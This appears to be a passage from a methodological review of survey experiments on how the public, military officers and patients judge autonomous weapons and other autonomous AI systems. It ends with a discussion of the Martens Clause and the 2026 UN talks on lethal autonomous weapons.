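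The sample is also small for this question. Three levels of autonomy and four purposes make twelve combinations, with about 70 ratings each. Lushenko's margins of error for the main averages suggest a margin of about 0.10 for the difference between strikes and other uses. With that margin, the true interaction could easily be zero if the estimate is 0.04, and could be quite small if the estimate is 0.12. The results are consistent with the idea that autonomy is worse when it is used to kill, but they are weak evidence for it.

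The evidence on casualties is clearer. Officers trusted the AI less once it caused more than 20–22 civilian deaths, regardless of how much it contributed to the mission. Several said they compared civilian deaths with soldiers saved, and one would accept civilian casualties if the AI saved at least as many US soldiers.

### Limits of the officer survey

These officers were a convenience sample, so they don't represent the US military, let alone the public. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, students training to become officers. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed the most to the mission.

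The survey also measured trust rather than approval, and the two can differ. The scenarios didn't vary the target, so officers had to imagine what a strike would hit. If most pictured people, their low trust in fully autonomous strikes may be about machines killing people, and it might not apply to a strike on an empty radar station. Lushenko lists varying the target as a subject for future research, with examples ranging from individual people to buildings and networks.

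It is unclear what kind of AI the officers had in mind. The journal article presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those in a war room, while the shorter account presents them as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The introduction to the scenarios mentioned neither, only "a new AI-enabled military technology", which could be a drone or a planning tool. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, but suggests that anyone who disagrees could add scenarios explicitly about strategy.

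### Giving the public reasons to accept autonomous weapons

Horowitz's 2016 experiment followed up on Carpenter's finding that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Some respondents answered a question much like Carpenter's. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* explains that others first read about the weapons' military effectiveness or their use in protecting US troops. For example, some read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, and others read that they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context.

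Carpenter's response, *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), reports that among people who read no reasons, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favor and 15% were unsure. Among those who read that the weapons were necessary and effective, 50% remained opposed. If these two figures are comparable, the extra support must have come from people who had been unsure rather than from opponents.

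Carpenter's main complaint was that the experiment offered only reasons in favor. None of the versions mentioned civilian deaths, malfunctions or a greater risk of war, all of which people had raised when Carpenter asked them to explain their views. Carpenter pointed out that in Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein's research on nuclear weapons, willingness to use them depended heavily on how many civilians the attack would harm.

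Horowitz replied that Carpenter had already shown that people oppose the weapons without extra information, so the useful test was whether anything would lower that opposition. If even favorable information had changed nothing, that would have been strong evidence of fixed opposition. This is a good reason to include the favorable versions. But without versions in which the weapons perform worse than others, the experiment can show that support can rise, but not how far it would fall. Horowitz agreed that the effect of worse performance was worth testing.

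Every version described autonomous weapons, which is a further problem for anyone interested in autonomy itself. Suppose that reading about protection for troops raises support for an autonomous drone from 40% to 50%, and would also raise support for a remote-controlled drone from 60% to 70%. The information would then make the autonomous drone more popular without changing how much people mind the autonomy. Lushenko cites Horowitz's result as a sign that autonomy and purpose interact, but showing that would require a comparison group that reads about weapons under human control.

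The public also seems to become more favorable when other countries have such weapons. A Gallup poll described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% favored it, but opinions shifted when the question supposed that another country was working on them. The 48% and 39% are almost the same as Horowitz's figures from nine years earlier, though the match may be a coincidence because AI-enabled weapons needn't be autonomous.

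*AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found in an experiment that telling people rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for the weapons. This information didn't change support for international cooperation to limit the use of AI in war, so people who want to keep up with other countries don't necessarily want an unrestricted race.

Among Lushenko's officers, by contrast, trust was similar whichever other country used the technology. These results are compatible because Lushenko's study measured trust and the others measured support. If China has an autonomous drone, that may be a reason for the United States to build one, but it is no reason to believe that the American version will work. One officer even worried that China would know how to counter a technology it had already adopted.

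### Choosing between soldiers and machines in Japan

Information about casualties may explain why Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, found much more acceptance than the American polls. In June 2022 they asked people in Japan to imagine being a decision-maker in Country A, which was at war with Country B. A battle was taking place in a city in Country B, and the respondent had to decide whether to send soldiers or autonomous weapons. The scenario gave these casualties:

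| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 combatants | 100 combatants and 100 civilians |
| Autonomous weapons | None | 100 in total |

Respondents also answered the same question about remote-controlled weapons, and again about autonomous weapons with Japan in place of Country A:

| Scenario | Would use the weapon | Would not | Hard to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Country A | 49% | 24% | 27% |
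| Remote-controlled weapons, Country A | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Autonomous weapons, Japan | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Twice as many people would use the autonomous weapons as would not. But the weapons always led to fewer casualties, and respondents were told to ignore cost. The 49% who would use them were accepting weapons that save ten of their own side's soldiers and halve the other side's losses, so the result doesn't show how many would accept them if soldiers did equally well.

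Comparing the first two rows gives a better idea of how people felt about autonomy, since the remote-controlled weapons were also an alternative to sending soldiers. Support was 8 points higher with a human operator. Arai and Matsumoto say this difference isn't significant and conclude that people saw little difference between the two weapons. That conclusion seems too strong, because the margin of error for such a difference is about 6.5 points with 445 respondents, even before accounting for the same people answering both questions. The result is less clear if the undecided are excluded, since the gap then shrinks to about 6 points.

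In Arai and Matsumoto's study, which they call a randomized controlled experiment, everyone answered all three questions and only the order was random. People who had just agreed to use one weapon may have wanted to seem consistent about the next, which would make the differences between scenarios look smaller. Using only the first scenario each person read would avoid this problem. Since the order was random, this would be a proper experiment, but with about 150 people per scenario it would have a margin of error of 11 points.

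The third scenario was meant to test whether people are more willing to use autonomous weapons to defend their own country. Support was about 10 points higher than in the first scenario. But replacing Country A with Japan changes both the reason for fighting and the nationality of the soldiers the weapons would save. People may care more about Japanese lives whatever the mission is.

When asked whether autonomous weapons would increase or reduce civilian casualties in Country B, 37% of respondents said they would increase them, which contradicted the scenario. It stated that the weapons would cause 100 casualties in total, while soldiers would cause 100 among civilians alone. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because the researchers had already dropped 755 of the original 1,200 respondents for failing data quality checks, including whether they understood what an autonomous weapon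 was. Either people disbelieved the numbers or they answered about autonomous weapons in general.

Respondents' choices were closely related to their beliefs about civilian casualties. Among those who thought the weapons would reduce casualties, 78% would use them, compared with 41% of those who expected an increase. The researchers take this as evidence that civilian casualties influence the decision, but it is only a correlation because the scenario never varied the number of casualties.

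The researchers asked the 107 Japanese respondents who had refused to use autonomous weapons for their reason. Of these, 51 people, only 11% of the full sample, chose the answer that it is against human dignity for machines to kill and injure people. Another 31 chose the lack of responsibility for accidents, and only 13 chose the possibility of technical failure. Nobody in the main American experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice. The countries may differ, but the questions were also different. The Japanese respondents picked from a list, and may have seen dignity as a respectable name for a vague unease, while the Americans had to answer in their own words.

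### Trust and blame at different levels of autonomy

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied autonomy in three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments measured support for using military force, two kinds of trust in the system, and how much people blamed a drone's operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Moving from full human control to full machine control had little effect on trust in the system's reliability. But interpersonal trust, the kind one person has in another, fell as the machine became more autonomous.

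This may help to explain Lushenko's results. Lushenko defines trust in terms of reliability, but the officers answered a general question about how much they trusted the AI. Some of the 0.09 drop could therefore come from a feeling that a machine isn't something to trust with a decision, even if it works. But officers may really doubt the reliability of autonomous systems more than the public does. Researchers could find out by asking officers separately how reliable they think the AI is and how much they trust it.

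Zwald and colleagues also found that people blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. That makes sense, because the operator did less. But the result doesn't show where the rest of the blame went. People might have blamed the machine, as in the University of Essex experiments mentioned earlier, or the commander who ordered the mission, or nobody. The result supports the fear that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability only if people blamed nobody.

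An earlier Dutch experiment by Verdiesen and colleagues, which Arai and Matsumoto describe, also found that autonomy changes some judgments and not others. Military personnel and civilians read about a vehicle speeding towards a supply convoy in a war zone. A drone, either human-controlled or autonomous, responded. People rated the two drones' actions as equally harmful and equally fair, but they were more anxious about the autonomous drone. Military respondents thought the human-controlled drone showed more respect for human dignity, while civilians saw no significant difference.

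A person who judges two drones equally harmful and still prefers the one with a human operator is reacting to something other than the expected harm. Arai and Matsumoto object that anxiety is an emotion and not a moral value, but anxiety may be how that reaction shows up in a survey. The anxiety could also reflect a fear about what drones without an operator would do on other missions.

### Errors and enemies in four countries

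Many experiments on autonomous weapons, including the Boko Haram scenario described earlier, use terrorists or insurgents as the enemy. People may be more willing to accept any weapon against terrorists, so these studies may overstate support. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by randomly varying whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. It also randomly varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

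Peace Research Center Prague reports that the type of enemy had no significant effect. Since information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, the American results about errors probably aren't specific to Americans or to the fight against terrorism. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

The experiment suggests that it matters little to people who the enemy is, but not that they would view a strike on soldiers the same way as a strike on an unmanned vehicle. Terrorist groups and states both have fighters, vehicles and buildings, and people may care much more about which of these a drone attacks than about which enemy they belong to.

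### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues wasn't an experiment. As mentioned earlier, everybody rated the same six uses of AI, which form a grid:

| | Non-lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analyze satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identify potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommend safe evacuation routes, using current combat information | Suggest attack options during combat |
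| Autonomous | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

Most averages were on the favorable side of the seven-point scale. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The three non-lethal uses got fairly similar ratings, while support for the lethal ones fell with each step toward autonomy. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was larger in the European countries than in China and Taiwan.

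Going from a human in the loop to full autonomy lowered support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and the sample of 9,000 people is large enough to rule out chance. This looks like the interaction that Lushenko's survey was too small to measure well. But the difference can't be attributed to lethality alone, because the AI's task changed along with its autonomy. In the lethal scenarios, it went from making suggestions about an attack to doing the killing itself. In the non-lethal scenarios, it went from helping get people to safety to jamming the enemy's radios.

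The labels also don't quite match the descriptions. An AI that suggests attack options leaves a human to choose and carry out the attack, which is decision support as defined earlier. Both upper rows of the grid therefore describe decision support, and no item describes a weapon that picks its target and waits for approval. The survey can't show how people would feel about such a weapon, though many of them may take "human control" to mean that arrangement.

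The autonomous weapon's defensive role may have the opposite effect and make it more acceptable. Jungherr and colleagues mention this, and expect that people with principled objections would have reacted more strongly to an offensive weapon. Without randomization, one can't tell whether the six descriptions overstate or understate the dislike of autonomy.

With a small change to the survey, half of the respondents could have read that the defense system destroys enemy units "without human intervention", and the other half that it does so "only if an operator approves". The difference between their answers would measure the effect of autonomy for that use, including the effect of whatever people infer from it. A similar change to the item about drones that disrupt communications would measure the effect for a non-lethal use, and comparing the two would show whether the effect of autonomy depends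 on the use.

### Who supports military AI

The fixed list is better suited to comparing people because everyone rated the same descriptions, so differences between hawks and doves can't come from reading about different weapons. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected to lethal autonomy on principle, for example, whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Across all six uses, people who agreed were about as supportive as everyone else (standardized coefficient −0.02), but they were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force (−0.17). People with this objection seem to apply it to autonomous weapons but not to AI that reads satellite images.

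Still, −0.17 is surprisingly weak, given that the statements and the weapon scenario describe nearly the same thing. People's views of how much AI benefits society predicted their support for the weapon far better (0.74). Maybe some people agree with a principle but make an exception for a defense system that protects their own side.

The way people use rating scales could also be part of the explanation. People who thought AI was risky were more supportive of military AI, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may want their own country to have it, or that high risk ratings mostly reflect a belief that AI is important. But some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question is, which would make almost any two ratings rise together. This habit could create a positive link between risk and support, and hide part of a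 negative link between principled opposition and support. An experiment that compares randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

People in different countries may also use the scale differently, which would make average support hard to compare between countries. Jungherr and colleagues tested for this and found that country averages are comparable only with separate scores for lethal and non-lethal uses. The higher support in China does, however, agree with the four-country experiment.

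### What each study varied

The table shows which of four features each study randomized: autonomy, mission, target and effectiveness. A dash means the researchers don't list the feature among those they randomized. Allison and colleagues' experiment on nuclear and other weapons is there for comparison.

| Study | Autonomy | Mission | Target | Effectiveness | Other features varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
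| Lushenko | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, as contribution to the mission | Platform, precision, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, regulation, other users |
| Horowitz's 2016 experiment | – | Partly, as protecting troops | – | Yes | – |
| Arai and Matsumoto | – | – | – | – | Order of the scenarios |
| Zwald and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | – | – | – | – | Risk of hitting civilians, responsibility |
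| Rosendorf and colleagues | – | – | Partly, as type of enemy | – | Risk of hitting the wrong target |
| *AI on the Battlefield?* | – | – | – | – | Whether rivals or allies are developing the weapons |
| Jungherr and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – |
| Allison and colleagues | – | – | Partly, as country attacked | Yes | Type of weapon, number of people killed |

Some studies with a dash for autonomy did compare autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones, but not by random assignment. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, every respondent chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one, and Arai and Matsumoto asked every respondent about both kinds of weapon.

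None of these studies reports randomizing all four features. Lushenko's comes closest, with three, but it has fewer than a thousand ratings, and the drone study designed earlier would need about 14,000 to detect a 10-point interaction between autonomy and mission. The biggest gap is that no study in the table varied both how autonomous a weapon is and whether it attacks people or equipment. Varying both would show whether people object to machines killing people or to machines using any force without permission. In the second case, they would object to an autonomous strike on an empty radar station as much as to one on soldiers.

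## Results for civilian AI

Civilian uses of AI, such as screening job applications, can help show whether people object to machines making decisions or only to machines killing people. Some of the aversion appears even when no killing is involved. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis when a human clinician would make it, compared with 26% when a computer would. Both groups read the same information about accuracy.

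That 14-point gap may still reflect worries about performance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites Longoni and colleagues' finding that people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances. So someone can believe that a computer is as accurate as a doctor on average and still expect it to do worse for them.

Some of the aversion is to AI in general. The same article on medical education describes an experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 American adults trusted a physician less if the text mentioned that the physician used AI assistance.

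Weapons may be a special case, however. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 to rate their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 to 4. In 2020, average support was below the midpoint of 2.5 for all four, at 2.41 for vehicles, 2.37 for surgery, 2.36 for cyber defense and only 2.03 for weapons. But the survey didn't include human-operated versions, so the low score for weapons could come from people who dislike any weapon. Horowitz himself made this objection to Carpenter's question.

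The survey found that 42% of people who had never used a ridesharing app supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. People who are used to letting a stranger drive may find it easier to let a computer do it, though the survey shows only a correlation. It also didn't vary how safely the vehicles drove.

### Human control against accuracy

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* is the cleanest test so far. It asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose one hiring system from each of eight pairs. The systems varied randomly in who decides, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and four safeguards, such as a right to appeal to a human.

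Job seekers were 27 points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision than if the AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had almost the same effect, at 28.5 points. The error rate described the whole system, so respondents who believed it had no reason to expect fewer wrongful rejections with a human. They could still have expected a human to make fairer mistakes, or to hire fewer unsuitable people.

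A right to appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 16 points on average, and this effect changed by less than 3 points as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, the effect should have grown with the error rate. The researchers could not establish the same stability for human involvement, but they found no support for its value rising with the error rate. They read the results as consistent with applicants valuing procedure partly for its own sake. That seems plausible, although the table didn't show how often appeals succeed, and even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten.

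Medical experiments give people a similar trade-off. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between visits in which an AI diagnoses a rash. Having a clinician present raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18 percentage points. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, an AI as good as a general practitioner raised the chance by 19 points, and an AI better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points.

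The researchers' conclusion that performance matters most depends on how good the AI is to begin with. If it is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than adding a clinician does. This comparison seems more relevant than one that starts from a worse AI, because a hospital would probably not use an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. The clinician attribute also covers only whether a clinician is present, not who makes the diagnosis, and some patients may just want company or someone to answer questions.

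In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), Pearce, Carter and colleagues specified the AI's role more precisely. They asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between programs that differed in who reads the mammograms, how accurate the AI is and four other features. Their statistical model gives each feature a weight. Compared with two specialists who both see the AI's results, an AI working alone has a weight of −1.153. If two programs are otherwise identical, the predicted share of people who choose the AI-only program is

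> 1 / (1 + e^1.153) = 24%

Accuracy has a weight of 0.022 for each percentage point of radiologists whom the AI outperforms. Raising that figure from 75% to 100%, the full range in the study, therefore adds 0.55. The following predictions, calculated from these weights, are for choices against a program with two specialists:

| Who reads the mammograms | Chosen if both AIs are equally accurate | Chosen if its AI beats all radiologists and the other beats 75% |
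|---|---|---|
| One specialist and the AI | 43% | 56% |
| The AI first, then specialists unless the risk is very low | 35% | 48% |
| The AI alone | 24% | 35% |

Better AI accuracy can make up for losing one specialist but not for losing both. The accuracy figure describes only the AI, not the whole program, so a woman could reasonably believe that two specialists and a mediocre AI together miss fewer cancers than an excellent AI alone. Her objection to losing both specialists therefore isn't necessarily a matter of principle.

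Pearce and colleagues also grouped respondents who made similar choices. About 40% cared mostly about accuracy and had no clear objection to the AI working alone. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% had milder concerns. That looks more like the divided country described earlier than the uniform one, though people whose choices showed a strong dislike of AI might still accept it if it were accurate enough.

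Other studies of medical AI differ on which attributes matter most. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of 30 applications. But in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of 596 people in Singapore, the most important attributes were who takes responsibility and how explainable the AI is. Such rankings depend heavily on the levels of each attribute that a study included, as with autonomy and casualties.

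### Welfare, tax and bail

Research on public services shows how many other beliefs come with the idea of AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited about 1,200 people in the UK and analyzed answers from 1,198 of them. Each person read three short texts in random order, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each topic, the computer randomly picked one of five versions. The first described human officials, and the second described AI and its benefits. The other three added a problem to the second version:

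- dependency, meaning that the government can no longer manage without the AI;
- contestability, meaning that people can hardly challenge its decisions;
- assessability, meaning that nobody knows how it reaches them.

After each text, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense that citizens are losing control, both from 1 to 7:

| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
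|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and low contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and low assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

AI described as having benefits increased trust but made people feel less in control. The increase in trust may have little to do with AI. The text about human tax officials mentions tedious work, mistakes and late refunds, whereas the AI catches typos in seconds and saves money. A fast and accurate human office might have earned as much trust. The drop in perceived control is more interesting because it occurred even though the AI seemed to perform better.

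A pretest with 301 other people suggests a reason. The text about AI's benefits mentions none of the three problems, yet it increased agreement that the government could no longer function without AI by 0.81 points, about half the 1.57-point increase from the text about dependency. It also made the government's decisions seem harder to scrutinize, by 0.36 points compared with 1.00 for the text about assessability. It did not significantly reduce respondents' belief that they could challenge an unfair decision. People therefore infer some dependency and secrecy from AI itself, which is a failure of information equivalence if the aim is to measure their reaction to AI alone.

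People also associate the three problems with one another. Reading about dependency made decisions seem harder to scrutinize and challenge, although the text was mainly about lost expertise. This may be why all three versions had such similar effects on trust and control, and it means the experiment can't show which problem matters most.

The wording also makes the results harder to interpret. The dependency text about taxes includes layoffs and systematic errors, and the contestability text ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", so respondents could be reacting to any of these. Human offices can also be secretive and hard to challenge, but the experiment didn't include a scenario with such an office. A better design would vary the right to appeal, the explanation and the error rate separately, for both human officials and AI.

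### Delegation in everyday life

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about handing personal tasks to an AI agent, meaning a program that can carry out a task by itself. The study covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Everyone rated one task from each area, and wanted the AI to do the most in travel and communication and the least in mental health:

| Area | How much of the task the AI should do (0 = none, 4 = all) |
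|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Respondents also rated their trust in three ways of doing each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI together. Respondents trusted a human working with an AI almost exactly as much as a human alone, and trusted an AI alone about 0.4 points less than either.

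The researchers randomized only which of the five tasks in each area a person saw. Everyone rated all three ways of doing the task, and the descriptions gave no error rates. The lower trust in AI could therefore reflect doubts about its competence, a dislike of autonomy or both. The sample was also unusually comfortable with AI, since everyone had used it and 62% had a positive attitude to it.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but a human keeps control of important decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted the AI to find appointment times but ask before booking. But only 9% of the written answers explicitly mentioned keeping approval or a veto, compared with 48% that asked the AI to perform the task. The question went only to people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task, so the answers exclude the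 strongest opponents.

Some reasons for refusing AI have no equivalent in war. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, and someone who enjoys cooking may turn down a perfect robot chef. Preferences also depend on what the AI has to judge. In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found a stronger preference for AI when it checked compliance with moral rules than when it made moral decisions (average scores of 47 and 34).

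### An experiment on weapons and judges

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan for an experiment that covers both military and civilian uses of AI, with about 1,500 American adults. Each person is randomly assigned to read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges, and about either a fully autonomous system or one in which a human authorizes or can override each decision. Each of the four groups has about 375 people.

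Respondents first choose between the existing human system and the AI with no stated difference in results. The AI's stated improvement then rises in steps from 1% to 30%, and up to 100% for those who keep refusing. Each improvement applies to one of three outcomes: performance (military success or public safety), fairness to people (protecting civilians or treating groups equally) or cost. A person's "switching point" is the smallest improvement at which they choose the AI, and anyone who refuses every offer is a "never-switcher".

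Respondents can also change a $100 donation to a group that opposes the AI in question, such as Stop Killer Robots, but expressing their view this way slightly reduces their own possible bonus. The researchers carry out one randomly selected respondent's choice.

Chan and Kurtis planned to collect data in late May 2026 and don't appear to have published results yet. The most useful number will be the difference in the share of never-switchers between the autonomous and overseen versions. If 30% always refuse autonomous weapons and 20% always refuse overseen ones, most of the never-switchers probably object to AI weapons of any kind. Some may still have conditional objections, because they would accept a weapon that improved both military success and civilian protection but aren't offered one at the switching stage.

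The comparison between weapons and judges will be less precise. By the earlier formula, 375 people per group gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 14 points in the share who accept the AI. It could easily miss a smaller one. The "human oversight" version also combines approval with supervision, so the results can't show which of them people want.

### Comparing weapons with civilian uses

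Until those results appear, comparisons have to rely on separate studies, which don't establish that people mind autonomy three times as much in hiring as in war. A hiring system scored 27 points lower when the AI decided alone, whereas full autonomy lowered the military officers' trust by only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two numbers measure different things because the job seekers had to choose between two systems, while the officers rated their trust in one technology at a time. The hiring study compared an AI deciding alone with a human making the final decision, and the officer survey compared full autonomy with a vaguer "mixed control". The job seekers were also judging systems that might reject them, and *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* points out that people react differently to decisions about themselves than to decisions they observe.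 Even among medical studies, Zhang and colleagues use their importance scores only to describe preferences within each study, not to compare sizes between studies.

A common design would randomly assign both the use of AI and its degree of autonomy, and ask everyone the same approval question. It would describe who decides in the same way for every use. Each scenario would give the error rate of the whole system, including any human, and the consequences of a mistake. Respondents would judge every use as citizens, not as the person affected.

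The uses also need to separate killing from the military setting. Comparing a hiring system with an armed drone changes both at once. These scenarios would help:

| | Nobody is likely to die | Someone may die by accident | The system is meant to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Sorting job applications | Driving a delivery truck | – |
| Military | Jamming an enemy radar | Driving a supply truck far from the fighting | Attacking enemy soldiers |

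If people object to machines making decisions in general, autonomy should lower approval in all five scenarios. If they object to machines killing on purpose, autonomy should lower approval much more for the attack on soldiers than for the two truck scenarios. Comparing the two truck scenarios would show whether the military setting matters by itself. Each cell of the design should have several scenarios, since people might dislike something particular about trucks.

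The five cells, each with two degrees of autonomy, make ten combinations. Detecting a 10-point difference between two cells in the effect of autonomy would take 784 answers per combination by the earlier formula, or 7,840 in total.

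## Using the results in law and policy

Public opinion can matter legally because of the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war that dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers are still protected by general principles of international law, which come from custom, humanity and the "dictates of public conscience".

Human Rights Watch cited the clause in *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter ran the 2013 poll to test whether people were as horrified by "killer robots" as the organization claimed, according to Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva. Campaigners have since used polls in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

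1. If no treaty covers a weapon, states should consult the public conscience.
2. Opinion polls show what the public conscience requires.
3. Polls show that most people oppose autonomous weapons.
4. Autonomous weapons therefore violate the Martens Clause.

Polls can establish that most people are opposed, as Carpenter's did for Americans, but it is harder to show that polls reveal the public conscience. A reader commenting on Horowitz's reply to Carpenter noted that there is little agreement on what "public conscience" means, and suggested that international lawyers' writings might be better evidence of it than surveys. Horowitz cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that public attitudes are only one part of the public conscience. If Asaro is right, a poll could support the legal argument but couldn't settle it.

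### The UN talks in late 2026

A treaty on autonomous weapons would make the Martens Clause less important, because states would no longer have to infer the rules from general principles. Governments discuss such a treaty mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 preparing for negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the group's task as formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states didn't have to agree in advance whether the rules would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, reported that in September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a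 United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it didn't reflect all the progress the group had made.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move toward a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The members ended the conference on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that decisions require consensus among the 128 member states and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98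 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down.

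Russia argued at the conference that existing law governs autonomous weapons. If that is right, the Martens Clause has little or no gap to fill, whatever the polls show. Most participating governments replied that the existing laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting.

Survey researchers could provide evidence while the experts draft the text. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which could mean that an operator approves every attack or only that an operator can stop one. An experiment that tested several degrees of autonomy could show which of these would satisfy most objectors. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. None of the military studies described earlier can show whether the public also distinguishes between autonomous weapons that target people and those that don't.

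### The 2016 dispute, step by step

Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about whether survey experiments have any bearing on the Martens Clause. Horowitz's reasoning was:

- Support for autonomous weapons rises when people read that the weapons are effective or protect US troops.
- Opposition therefore depends on context and could still change.
- Anyone who claims to speak for the public conscience, on either side, should have to meet a high standard of evidence.
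- It is therefore too early to argue that autonomous weapons violate the clause because the public opposes them.

Carpenter agreed that the extra information changed some answers but thought this was irrelevant to the clause, because people nearly always answer differently if a survey gives them reasons to. Carpenter pointed to the political scientist Sarah Kreps's finding that polls overstated Americans' support for drone strikes because their questions assumed the strikes were legal and effective. Support was lower when the questions left out those assumptions. Carpenter argued that researchers who want to learn what people think should ask a plain question and let people give their reasons in their own words.

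Carpenter's deeper objection was about what a conscience is. A person can believe that torture is wrong and still approve of it when a survey describes a ticking bomb and a prisoner who will talk under torture. On this view, scenarios that stress military usefulness measure when people would set their moral beliefs aside for practical reasons, even though they still hold those beliefs. Carpenter added that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even though such scenarios swayed some of them.

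The reasons people gave in the 2013 survey also mattered to Carpenter. The vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces and didn't mention protecting civilians, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. Carpenter concluded that public opinion might be split but that the public conscience "clearly favors caution".

Horowitz answered that the experiment tested how opinions might shift once politicians and campaigners start making their case, and that he had never claimed it measured the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answer may not reflect a settled view. Open-ended questions have problems too, since people often struggle to explain a moral intuition, and someone with no firm opinion may give a different reason the next day.

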